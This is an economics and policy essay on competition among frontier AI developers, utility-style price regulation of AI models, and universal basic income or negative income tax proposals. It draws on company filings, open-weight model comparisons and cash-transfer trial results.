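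Profits do not yet look like a monopolist's. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, on revenue of $16.8 billion. Its prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), which Mowshowitz explains as an accounting effect of the company's rising share price. A low margin is weak evidence of competition, though, because a company with great power over its customers could charge high prices and spend the money on its next model.

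Spending on that scale is a barrier to entry. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) highlights $441 billion of commitments, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. A newcomer would need investors willing to back commitments of that size before it had any customers.

Menlo's estimates also give a rough idea of how much developers spend on duplicate work. They spend about $102.5 billion a year building models, equal to 58% of the $176.8 billion that businesses spend on using AI. That percentage somewhat overstates the burden because it leaves out consumer spending. If three developers split the $102.5 billion equally and did identical work, merging them would save two-thirds of it, or about $68 billion a year.

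The companies' work is not identical, so the true saving would be smaller. Goldstein and Salib point out that even leading experts disagree about how to improve AI, so a single developer that saved the cost of other companies' failed approaches might also miss the one that succeeded.

Growth in AI spending could make room for more developers if it continues. Businesses' yearly spending on AI was $33 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the current rate. But *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports, from the expense-card company Ramp's data, that its American customers' AI spending rose by only 1.65% in October, or about 22% a year at that pace. One month of data is weak evidence, but if research costs kept rising faster than that, the weakest of the leading developers would struggle to keep up.

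### How close the followers are

Goldstein and Salib's case depends most on open-weight models, which have stayed close behind proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on a common index. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until the next release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

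Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. That delay may be too long for a bank defending itself against hackers who use the best models, but the tenant writing to her landlord would not notice it.

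Open-weight developers have also tended to catch up faster with each wave of progress. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras, defined by larger training runs, then by reasoning, then by agents. At the start of each era, one company took the lead and others worked out how it had done so. Open-weight developers took half as long to catch up with the first model of each new era as in the era before.

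Open-weight models' share of the tokens that American businesses use rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026, according to Menlo. Their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%, because they cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. Goldstein and Salib say that a leading developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do. This is probably true, but the spending figures suggest that those tasks, together with customers' reluctance to switch, account for most of the market's revenue.

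Published scores may also understate the leaders' advantage because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to vetted users, so most businesses cannot buy the model a follower would need to match.

Followers can also learn from the leaders' models without the leaders' consent. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, which is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Vipra and Korinek had already listed open models built this way in 2023, and Cloutier and colleagues count distillation among the reasons that no advance stays secret. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing products, but a company that sells answers to millions of people cannot easily check how all of them use those answers. It could protect itself by selling its best model to fewer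 customers, but it would lose revenue that pays for the next one.

Governments could weaken the followers more quickly by banning open weights. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Chinese models accounted for 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, so even a ban limited to Chinese models would remove most of the cheap competition in the United States. The leading developers would then have much more power over prices, even though the cost of making AI had not changed.

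### If AI speeds up AI research

All this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the AI research. Vipra and Korinek warned that models able to improve themselves could change the market entirely, by giving lasting advantages to companies that invested even more heavily at the start. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its business plan depends mainly on AI building better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

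A small lead in AI could become dangerously large if the leader's model speeds up its research. Suppose the leader starts three months ahead and its model lets it do two months' worth of research every month, while its rival still does one. After a year, the leader is 15 months' worth of research ahead. If it also keeps the model private, the rival can't copy it to catch up.

However, the rival could also speed up its own research by using an open-weight model, and copying a discovery usually takes less work than making it. If both companies' research doubled in speed, the rival could stay three months behind the leader, but those three months would contain twice as much progress. Customers would then have a stronger reason to pay for the best model, so the leader could charge more even though its lead was still three months.

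So far, followers have caught up with the leader faster in each new era. But a company that automated its research would be starting a new era, and leads have been largest at the start of an era. How long its lead lasted would depend partly on chips, because even an excellent AI researcher needs computing capacity to test its ideas.

### Chips and cloud

The market for AI models could be competitive even if another part of the supply chain were a monopoly. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible world in 2045 in which four AI companies each earn $10 trillion a year in revenue, but competition holds their profits to 1% of it. Their combined profit would be $400 billion, or 0.06% of world output, leaving very little for a government to tax and share out. Goldstein and Salib add that if another part of the supply chain had market power, its owners might collect the gains instead.

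ASML is the most plausible natural monopoly in the industry. Its chip-printing machines are extremely hard to develop and sold for up to $200 million each in 2022. Few companies buy such expensive machines, so a second manufacturer would have trouble recovering its costs. TSMC, which uses these machines, had 58.5% of the market for contract chip manufacturing in 2022, and only Samsung could make similarly advanced chips.

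Nvidia's position in chip design is less secure. Goldstein and Salib note that its margins have stayed high while AMD, Intel and Google have tried to enter the market. Google's success in designing its own chips suggests that a competitor with enough money can enter, so Nvidia's market power probably comes more from its head start than from one supplier being cheaper than two.

Cloud companies resemble the ping-pong factories, since each has to keep building data centres as demand grows. *An Antimonopoly Approach* attributes their power to high capital costs and to how hard it is for customers to switch providers. Some business customers have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch, because they would have to rewrite software and retrain staff. Some providers also charge customers to move their data out.

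The cloud market as a whole is less concentrated than the market for model APIs. Based on the shares of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it scores between about 1,300 and 1,850 on a measure of concentration, compared with about 4,100 for model APIs. This conflicts with Goldstein and Salib's impression that chips and cloud computing are substantially more concentrated than models, though they are probably right about chips.

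A regulator who looks only at market shares or the number of cloud companies can miss how heavily an individual customer depends on one supplier. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing capacity and one of its main investors.

### Rules that do not require a monopoly

Natural oligopoly describes the frontier better than natural monopoly does. The cost of keeping up leaves room for only a few developers, but the leader keeps changing and cheaper models follow within months. This weakens the economic case for a single provider, which would have to save more by avoiding duplicated research than it lost by having no rivals. It also weakens the case for controlling the prices of older abilities, which competition is already pushing down. (Goldstein and Salib would leave prices alone even if AI were a natural monopoly, for fear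 of slowing innovation.)

The case for nondiscrimination rules depends much less on whether one firm could serve the whole market at a lower cost than several. Utility law has long covered businesses that had competitors, and a customer can depend heavily on one supplier even in a market with three or four. Windsurf could have bought models from OpenAI or Google when Anthropic cut it off, but it had five days' notice and users who wanted Claude.

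## How regulated prices for AI could be set

Nondiscrimination rules do not limit how much an AI company can charge. If competition stopped keeping prices down, a regulator might have to set a maximum price. American utility commissions have set maximum prices for electricity for about a century, usually starting from the utility's costs.

### Prices based on cost

Under cost-of-service regulation, a commission works out how much money a utility needs in a year, which is its revenue requirement:

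*revenue requirement = running costs + depreciation + taxes + allowed return × undepreciated investment*

Depreciation spreads the cost of an investment over the years it is in use. The allowed return is what lenders and shareholders may earn on the part of the investment they have not yet recovered. *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide from NARUC, the association of American utility commissioners, calls this return "authorized (not guaranteed)" because a badly run company can earn less. The commission then divides the total by expected sales to get a price.

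Suppose an AI company spends $20 billion a year running its models and has just spent $10 billion on training. The regulator allows a 10% return and expects customers to use 13 quadrillion tokens (13 followed by 15 zeros) next year. These figures are invented and leave out taxes.

| | Model lasts two years | Model lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Depreciation | $5 billion | $10 billion |
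| Return on $10 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Revenue requirement | $26 billion | $31 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $2.38 |

The price depends heavily on a guess about how long the model will stay useful. A one-year error changes the whole price by 19%, whereas for a power line that lasts 40 years, it changes the yearly depreciation by less than 3%. Either way, the company earns only $1 billion above its costs, which would leave a government little to share out.

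Suppose the regulator chose two years, and after one year a rival starts selling an equally good model for $1.70. The first company still has $5 billion of training costs to recover. With a 10% return on that amount, its second-year price should be $1.96. If it matches the rival's price and keeps all its customers, it collects $22.1 billion. That covers its running costs but leaves only $2.1 billion of the $5.5 billion it was due for training. If it keeps the higher price and loses half its customers, it has to recover the same $5.5 billion from half as many tokens. The price then has to rise to $2.38, which drives away more customers.

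Electricity companies mostly avoid this problem because the law keeps rivals out of their territory. In a competitive market, as American Affairs explains, prices settle around the cost of serving extra demand, which is about $1.54 in this example, whereas utility prices are designed to recover money the company has already spent. A regulator could protect the AI company by keeping the cheaper rival out, but customers would pay more so that the company could recover what it spent on an old model.

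Someone has to bear the loss if the model becomes outdated early. Regulators traditionally count only assets that are "used and useful", according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Regulated Utility Annual Revenue Requirements (RR)* (2023), so a retired model would no longer count. Costs that a regulator disallows reduce investors' returns, according to a handout from IPU (2017), a utility research institute at Michigan State University. AI investors who expected such losses would ask from the start for a higher return or to recover the model's cost within one year, so customers would pay for the risk.

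### Five other ways to charge

A regulator does not have to set one price for all customers and all tokens, or recalculate the company's costs each year. The table shows how five alternatives would work in the two-year case.

| Design | Price per million tokens | What the regulator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Price cap that halves each year | $2.00, then $1.00, then $0.50 | How fast costs will fall |
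| Fixed charge plus usage price | $60 a year, plus $1.54 | Which costs rise with use, and how many customers there are |
| Peak pricing | $2.67 in busy hours, $1.33 in quiet ones | How busy the chips are, hour by hour |
| Ramsey pricing | $1.68 for households, $2.32 for businesses | How much each group would cut its use if prices rose |
| Free basic allowance | First million tokens a month free, then $2.20 | How much people use, and whether each account belongs to a different person |

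The economist Stephen Littlechild designed the best-known price cap for British Telecom, which the British government privatised in 1984. It is called RPI−X, after the retail price index:

*next year's maximum price = this year's maximum price × (1 + inflation − X)*

British Telecom's X was 3 percentage points, so its prices had to fall 3% a year after inflation. If the company cut its costs faster than that, it kept the difference until the next review. Some American commissions use similar multi-year plans.

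For AI, X would have to be far larger. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the training cost of a given ability halves every eight months, which is a fall of about 65% a year. If inflation were 3% and X were 53, the cap would halve each year. If costs actually fell by 65% a year, the cap would be nearly three times the cost after three years. If they fell by 35% a year, the cap would be less than half the cost, and the company would have to stop selling. NARUC lists a partial remedy, earnings sharing, in which customers receive some of any unexpectedly high profit. This protects customers but weakens the company's reason to cut costs.

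The cap would also have to cover new models. Otherwise the company could retire a capped model and sell its successor for more.

A fixed charge lets the usage price fall to the cost of running the model, so customers don't give up useful requests to avoid contributing to the training bill. The table assumes that 100 million customers split the $6 billion of depreciation and return equally, so the tenant who writes one letter to her landlord would pay $60 for it. To reduce the burden on light users, a regulator could put more of the fixed cost on businesses, perhaps according to how fast they want to be able to use tokens. Electricity companies do something similar with demand charges, which they often base on a customer's busiest 15, 30 or 60 minutes in the billing period.

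Peak pricing charges more in busy hours because a company needs enough chips for its busiest hour. The table assumes that customers use half the tokens in busy hours and pay twice as much for them. AI companies already give discounts to customers who can wait. Regulated peak pricing would also help in a shortage, because a published shortage price would let each customer decide which requests to drop, instead of the seller choosing whom to limit. NARUC describes electricity schemes that warn customers a day ahead and sometimes pay them to cut back. The gap between busy and quiet hours may be smaller for AI, since a developer can use idle chips to train new models or serve customers in other time zones.

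Ramsey pricing, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, recovers fixed costs mainly from customers whose use would change least:

*(price − running cost) ÷ price = k ÷ price sensitivity*

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which a group cuts its use when the price rises by 1%. The regulator uses the same *k* for every group and sets it just high enough to cover the fixed costs. In the table, households have a sensitivity of 2 and businesses 0.5, and each group uses half the tokens. These prices cover the costs while discouraging as little use as possible. Customers with the fewest alternatives, such as a hospital that has built its records system around one model, pay the most. The company knows these sensitivities much better than the regulator does, and it has a reason to exaggerate the fixed costs it needs to cover.

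A basic allowance works like an electricity tariff that charges less for the first block of use, perhaps 400 kilowatt-hours. An allowance of a million tokens a month would cover about 2,000 letters like the tenant's, but only 15 one-hour coding sessions of the kind Anthropic uses to illustrate its prices. If all 100 million customers used their full allowance, prices for paying users would be 10% higher. An electricity supplier can give each home one allowance through its meter, but the AI company would have to check identities because one person can open dozens of accounts.

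### What counts as a unit of AI

All these prices are per million tokens, but buyers want completed tasks. Suppose model A costs $2 per million tokens, uses a million tokens on a typical task and succeeds half the time. Model B costs $5 per million tokens, uses 600,000 on the same task and succeeds 90% of the time.

*cost per completed task = price per token × tokens used ÷ success rate*

By this measure A costs $4.00 and B costs $3.33. A regulator who capped both at $2 per million tokens might force B, the better bargain, off the market. The cap would also reward companies whose models use more tokens per task, because they could make up for the low price by selling more tokens.

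A cap on the price of a completed task would avoid that, but the regulator would need a set of standard tasks. Government statisticians face a similar problem when they adjust computer prices for quality improvements. Developers would have a strong reason to train their models for the official tasks, which would soon become too easy. Goldstein and Salib point out that benchmarks keep becoming useless because models reach near-perfect scores on them. They also observe that customers want different things. Some find Claude's "personality" less frustrating than ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT may solve a maths problem that Claude can't. A single quality score would suit neither the tenant nor an engineer designing chips.

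The regulator could instead set the price of an hour on a particular chip, which is nearly as easy to measure as a kilowatt-hour. This would work for cloud companies, but it would not limit what a model company charged for the chip's output, so customers might see none of the saving. For models, the most practical method is probably to set a price for each named version based on its own costs, without comparing it with others.

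### Quality cuts behind a fixed price

Sitaraman includes poor service, along with high prices, among the monopoly abuses that utility law is meant to prevent. An AI company with a capped price could save money by serving a compressed version of its model under the same name, giving the model less time to reason, or sending more questions to a smaller model. Customers notice a power cut immediately, but they might not notice these changes because the answers would still be fluent.

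The regulator could not simply forbid companies to substitute one model for another, because they may have safety reasons to do so. Anthropic, for example, already sends many biology and cybersecurity questions to less capable models for safety. But the regulator could require companies to record which model answered each request, and could buy answers anonymously to check them.

Such tests would be affordable. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks and the company quietly lets the rate fall to 78%. A regulator would need about 6,500 tasks before the change and 6,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. The tests would cost less than $90,000 at $6.72 a task, the average for Claude Fable 5.2 on a demanding coding test at one setting.

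It would be harder to keep writing thousands of tasks the company had not seen. Many uses also have no agreed right answer. Two lawyers might disagree about which version of the tenant's letter was better, and the worse version could still be the one that got her heating fixed.

### Research that serves several products

Commissions divide a utility's costs among groups of customers by working out which group causes them. An electrical transformer on a residential street serves the houses around it, but a discovery about how to train models may improve everything the developer sells. There is therefore no obvious way to divide the cost of the discovery.

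Suppose a company spends $9 billion on research that benefits both a regulated basic model and an unregulated advanced one. The basic model accounts for 90% of tokens but only 30% of revenue. If the regulator divides the cost by tokens, users of the basic model pay $8.1 billion. If it divides by revenue, they pay $2.7 billion. Spread over 13 quadrillion tokens, those amounts come to 62 cents and 21 cents per million tokens. The company would argue for dividing by tokens, because charging basic customers more would help it undercut rivals in the advanced market.

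Regulators would also have to decide who pays for failed training runs. According to NARUC, utilities can generally recover prudent spending and the cost of assets that are in use. A training run that produces a disappointing model may have been a sensible risk, but nobody uses the result. Charging customers for such failures gives the company less reason to avoid them, but if customers don't pay, the return on successful models has to be high enough to cover the losses.

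### Prices that go out of date

*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) explains that American utilities typically propose their spending for the next three to five years. The regulator usually bases prices on the costs of a single 12-month period, after a process that can involve expert testimony, cross-examination and appeals. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in 15 months, so a price based on one model's costs could easily still apply two or three models later.

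Commissions can adjust some prices between full reviews, then correct them once a year for what the company actually spent. An AI regulator could do this every quarter. But NARUC warns that a company has less reason to control a cost once it is sure to recover it.

Companies also choose when to ask for a review. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied four decades of American electricity and gas cases and found that utilities kept their current terms longer when those terms favoured them. Allowed returns rose quickly when interest rates and other measures of the cost of capital rose, but came down slowly when those measures fell.

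An AI company whose costs were falling would have an even stronger reason to wait. If the cost in the earlier example fell from $2 to $1 per million tokens and the price stayed the same for a year, customers would overpay by $13 billion. So the regulator would have to set review dates itself or tie the price to a formula. Even then, preventing gross overcharging would be a more realistic goal than setting precise prices. McNish, who supports utility regulation for true natural monopolies, calls it a "fool's errand" to try to match perfectly competitive prices.

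### The reward for owning more

Cost-of-service regulation can also encourage a company to own too much equipment. *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) models a monopoly whose regulator limits its rate of return. If the allowed return is higher than investors require, each additional dollar of investment earns shareholders a small extra profit. The company therefore uses more capital than it needs, even where hiring staff or renting would be cheaper.

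Suppose investors would accept a return of 7% a year and the regulator allows 10%. An AI company needs a batch of chips for four years. It can rent them for $280 million a year, or $1.12 billion in total. Buying them costs $1 billion, plus $175 million to give investors 7% on the undepreciated amount, for a total of $1.175 billion. Renting is cheaper, but the company earns no return on rent because it is a running cost. If the company buys, it can charge customers $1.25 billion, which covers the chips and a 10% return of $250 million. Shareholders gain $75 million more than they require, and customers pay $130 million more than if the company had rented.

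The effect depends on the return the regulator allows. Lecture notes from City, University of London explain that if the allowed return exactly equals the cost of capital, the company has no reason to prefer capital, but also no reason to keep any costs down. If the limit is as high as an unregulated monopoly's return, it has no effect, and the company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs. The notes add that a company that uses too much capital does not necessarily produce more, contrary to a common misreading. A regulated AI company might own more data centres without serving more customers.

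Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company may expand into other regulated markets even at a loss, because the capital it uses there adds to the total on which it can earn a return. The company could then drive out rivals with lower costs. An AI utility might therefore take over regulated cloud services that other companies could run more cheaply.

Economists long considered the evidence for overinvestment weak, but Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found some. They estimate that over three decades American regulators allowed utilities' shareholders returns one to five percentage points above the cost of equity, and that each extra point was associated with 3–4% more capital. In a 2026 version of the study, they widened the capital estimate to 2–4%. They put the total excess cost to customers at about $7 billion a year, most of it from the higher returns themselves and much less from the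 additional equipment.

If AI companies responded in the same way, a regulated company with $100 billion of data centres might build another $2 billion to $4 billion of them for each extra point. That is small compared with the roughly $800 billion that Anthropic has committed to computing capacity without any regulator's encouragement. If shareholders had financed half the data centres, the extra point would also cost customers $500 million a year directly. The effect would be most dangerous if the company were a protected monopoly, since a company with competitors can't charge customers for chips it didn't need.

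Regulation may already be encouraging data-centre construction. It lets electricity companies earn a return on new power lines and power stations, which gives them a reason to accept optimistic forecasts of AI's demand for power. Tech Policy Press's *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment* reports that 27 states had legislation pending in early 2026 on how to evaluate, charge and connect very large electricity users. One of the main issues is whether existing customers will have to pay for the new infrastructure if the expected data centres are never built.

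### Innovation under regulation

Goldstein and Salib object to price control mainly because they think it would slow the development of better models. They compare high profits at the frontier to a patent, which rewards an inventor with a temporary monopoly. Drawing on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, they argue that innovation is fastest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from an advance. They think today's AI market may be close to that level of competition, since leading companies earn extra profits from a new ability only until competitors catch up.

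Cost-based price control would suit risky research badly. A 10% return is reasonable for a power line that will almost certainly work. But if a developer thinks a $10 billion project has a one-in-three chance of success, it would need to collect about $30 billion from a success to break even. A regulator who looked only at the successful model would let the developer collect only $10 billion plus a return.

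Bell Labs, one of history's most inventive laboratories, belonged to a regulated monopoly, AT&T. It developed the transistor, the solar cell and the laser while regulators limited the return AT&T could earn. Its staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) attributes AT&T's steady research spending partly to this kind of regulation, which gave the company little reason to cut back.

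Watzinger and colleagues studied a 1956 settlement that made AT&T license 7,820 existing patents to other companies free of charge. They compared 4,533 of these patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and fields that inventors had previously cited equally often. In the few years after the settlement, other companies' citations of the AT&T patents rose by 17%, a sign that they were building on the inventions. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among larger, older companies. Four companies that already had access to the patents did not cite them more often, so a general boom in these technologies is an unlikely explanation.

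The gains came only outside the telephone equipment industry. The patents were free within that industry too, but Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Bell's own manufacturer, so a newcomer had few customers to sell to. If this pattern held for AI, making a dominant developer share its methods would help businesses in other fields more than direct rivals, who would also need a way to reach customers. Bell's prices were regulated both before and after 1956, so the 17% measures the effect of free licences and doesn't show how much price control reduces innovation.

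Studies of electricity come closer to testing that, because many countries relaxed regulation and opened their markets to competition. Research spending generally fell. *Powering Progress* (Sanyal and Cohen, 2009) found that American utilities cut it during the 1990s as soon as they expected restructuring, and again when legislators passed the necessary laws. The companies could no longer count on captive customers to pay for research.

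The effect on inventions is less clear. *Deregulation, market competition, and innovation of utilities* (Wang and Mogi, 2017) follows nine Japanese utilities from 1978 to 2014 and finds that deregulation and competition reduced research spending but led to more and better patents. *Electricity (de)regulation and innovation* compares 31 OECD countries and finds that patents fell after major reforms. It also finds an inverted-U relationship, which resembles the middle ground that Goldstein and Salib describe. *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries* (Jamasb and Pollitt) concludes that companies got more from each dollar of research after reform but did less basic research, which may hold back major advances later.

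Regulated companies can therefore pay for a lot of research, though they may spend the money less efficiently. This weakens the claim that price control would be a disaster for AI, but Goldstein and Salib's point about risky research mostly still holds. The electricity industry changes slowly, and utilities get much of their new technology from equipment makers whose prices aren't regulated. AI developers invent the product they sell, so limiting its price would directly limit the reward for improving it.

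A regulator could reduce the conflict by leaving a new model's price uncapped for a year and capping it after that, much as a patent expires. As long as open-weight models follow within months, the cap would rarely matter. If they stopped, customers would already have some protection and wouldn't have to wait for a regulator to hold its first hearings.

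## Universal basic income and what cash trials have found

Cheaper AI would do little for someone who had lost a job to AI and still had to pay rent. People who expect AI to replace a lot of paid work therefore often propose giving everyone cash.

### Who proposes cash, and when

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, puts basic income last in the plan he set out in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would first have governments measure job losses, reward employers who keep their staff, and insure workers against having to take a lower-paid job. If AI "permanently drives down the demand for labor", he expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support, and he names basic income as one way to provide it. He would fund it by taxing the companies concerned or raising capital gains tax.

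Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its policy proposals to the level of unemployment. At about 5%, it recommends training grants, wage insurance and wider access to investment accounts. At 10%, it prioritizes more generous unemployment insurance. It lists basic income only for "unprecedented" levels, along with public wealth funds and shared ownership, and Anthropic says it is less certain what would work then. The company has promised $200 million for research, including large trials of public policies.

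Elon Musk attaches fewer conditions. In an April 2026 post, he called "universal high income", sent out as federal cheques, "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI", but named no amount, according to The Washington Times (2026). He has also predicted that work will be optional within 20 years, and perhaps within 10, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026). Among politicians, Jason Stockwood, a British minister, called for a UBI to cushion job losses from AI, according to *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026).

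Altman helped to fund the largest American cash trial, but on 30 April 2026 he said he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. He said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and he now prefers collective ownership of compute, shares or something else. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, objects that private schemes of this kind would make people dependent on companies, and wants public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

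### Whether paid work is disappearing

All these proposals assume that AI will do lasting damage to what people can earn. Trammell and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, describe two ways this could happen. AGI could eliminate so many jobs that people without savings would have nothing to live on. Or well-paid jobs could survive while a much larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, greatly increasing inequality without mass unemployment.

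Forecasters disagree about how AI will affect jobs. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (Cheng and Schaal, 2026) describes one camp that sees AI as a normal technology, which will move workers between jobs as earlier ones did, and another that expects it to hollow out the working class within a decade. The first camp tends to recommend retraining and the second UBI. Amodei has suggested that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). Altman said in late 2025 that he was "not a long-term jobs doomer", though he expects a difficult transition (Fortune, 2026).

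The data for 2026 show little of this so far. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June that "you really have to squint to see anything happening", even among software engineers. The possible exception was junior developers, whose hiring had fallen slightly below its earlier trend. In the autumn Imas still found the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged", despite exponential gains in AI agents' abilities.

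Supporters of UBI point instead to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that employers blamed AI for 87,000 American job cuts between January and May 2026. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) cites this count. That is about 17,000 cuts a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count also relies on the reasons companies give, and Imas worries that some may lay people off mainly to avoid looking slow to adopt AI. But it leaves out people whom companies never hired because AI could do the work.

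This evidence offers little reassurance about 2028, because labour statistics reflect how businesses used the models they had already adopted, and a model that could do whole jobs could affect employment differently. Unemployment may also be the wrong measure. Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, and he gave Patel the example of American telephone operators, whose work was automated between about 1920 and 1940. Most of the operators found other jobs, but these paid less. A government that waited for high unemployment before paying a basic income would have given them nothing. Anthropic's framework accounts for this by advising governments to watch wages and labour's share of national income as well.

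### One household under two designs

A UBI and a negative income tax can leave a household with exactly the same money. Suppose the tenant lives with a partner. A UBI of $1,000 a month for each adult would bring them $24,000 a year, and the government might take 40% of everything they earned to help pay for it. A negative income tax could guarantee the same $24,000 and withdraw 40 cents of it for each dollar earned:

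*payment = $24,000 − 40% of earnings*

If the result is below zero, the household pays that amount in tax.

| Couple's earnings | UBI | Negative income tax | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Receives $24,000, pays no tax | Receives $24,000 | $24,000 |
| $30,000 | Receives $24,000, pays $12,000 | Receives $12,000 | $42,000 |
| $60,000 | Receives $24,000, pays $24,000 | Receives and pays nothing | $60,000 |
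| $100,000 | Receives $24,000, pays $40,000 | Pays $16,000 | $84,000 |

The couple keep 60 cents of each additional dollar under both designs, so the reward for extra work is the same too. The tax that funds a UBI can discourage work, as withdrawing a means-tested benefit can, even though nobody loses the UBI payment itself by earning more.

The designs differ in who gets the money and when. Suppose the couple earn $60,000 and one partner loses a $30,000 job in March. Under the UBI, they still receive $2,000 each month, and the tax on the lost wages stops automatically. Under the negative income tax, the government owes them $1,000 a month from March but can't pay until it learns that their income has fallen. If that takes three months, they are $3,000 short by then. A UBI also goes to each adult separately, whereas a negative income tax usually counts a couple's income together, so someone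 with a well-paid partner may receive nothing.

The UBI's drawback is the size of its budget. If the couple earns $60,000, the government sends them $24,000 and takes it all back in taxes. The net cost is the same as for a negative income tax with matching rates, but legislators would have to vote for far higher taxes. The choice of tax matters more than the choice between the two designs. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) presents an economic model in which a UBI reduces income inequality if a tax on capital or compute pays for it, but leaves inequality unchanged if the money comes from a tax on AI use.

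Google DeepMind's economists lean towards the negative income tax as a first step. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026) evaluates eleven policies for feasibility, effects on welfare and how well they would hold up in different futures. A companion research paper with the same title covers 24 policies and recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax. That recommendation is a structured judgement from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, not a trial result.

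The main practical argument for a negative income tax, which Imas made to Patel, is speed. It would put a floor under everyone's income on the day it became law, while shares given to citizens might take years to produce a useful return. It also suits a period when nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate. If AI eliminates few, most working households receive nothing and the scheme costs little. If the couple's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 because one of them moves to a worse job, as the telephone operators did, they receive $6,000 without having to prove that AI was responsible. If paid work disappeared altogether, nearly everyone would get the full amount, making the scheme a UBI for all but the owners of capital. Imas sees a political risk in both designs, because people who couldn't work would depend on a payment that a later government could stop.

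Neither would replace a professional salary. Patel raised the case of a laid-off engineer who had earned $200,000. A $12,000 payment would cover 6% of that, and voters with ordinary wages would probably not support paying the engineer the rest.

### What the trials paid

More than 250 guaranteed-income pilots have run in the United States in the past decade, according to Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). Most paid modest sums to a few hundred people or fewer. The five studies in the table, of four trials and one long-running state dividend, cover more of the questions that matter for AI.

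| Place and dates | Who received money | Payment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 low-income adults aged 21–40 | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 people on $50 a month |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25–58 | €560 a month for two years | Other unemployed people |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 122 people aged 21–40 living alone on middling incomes | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 people |
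| Kenya, from 2018 | Every adult in 195 villages, about 23,000 people | About $22 a month for two or 12 years, or about $500 at once | 100 villages |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents, including children | A yearly dividend, $1,606 in 2019 | Other American states |

The Finnish trial was unusual because it gave most recipients no extra money at first. The €560 replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, but recipients kept it if they found a job. The trial therefore tested whether people would work more if they didn't lose their benefits by working.

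### Effects on work

The research group OpenResearch ran the American trial in and around Dallas and Chicago. Participants' household incomes had averaged $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment added about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) analyses the results. The data were unusually complete, since 96% of participants answered the last main survey and most let the researchers check employers' payroll reports to the state.

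Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the control group, and their labour market participation rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Wages were rising in both groups, but recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than they would have without the money. Households earned 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Each recipient got $11,400 a year more than someone in the control group, so by that measure each recipient's household earned about $3,200 less and ended up roughly $8,200 better off.

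OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports a smaller effect, with 72% of recipients employed at the end compared with 74% of the control group. The two estimates probably differ partly because of the payroll records, which Vivalt and colleagues say appear to show a larger drop than the surveys alone.

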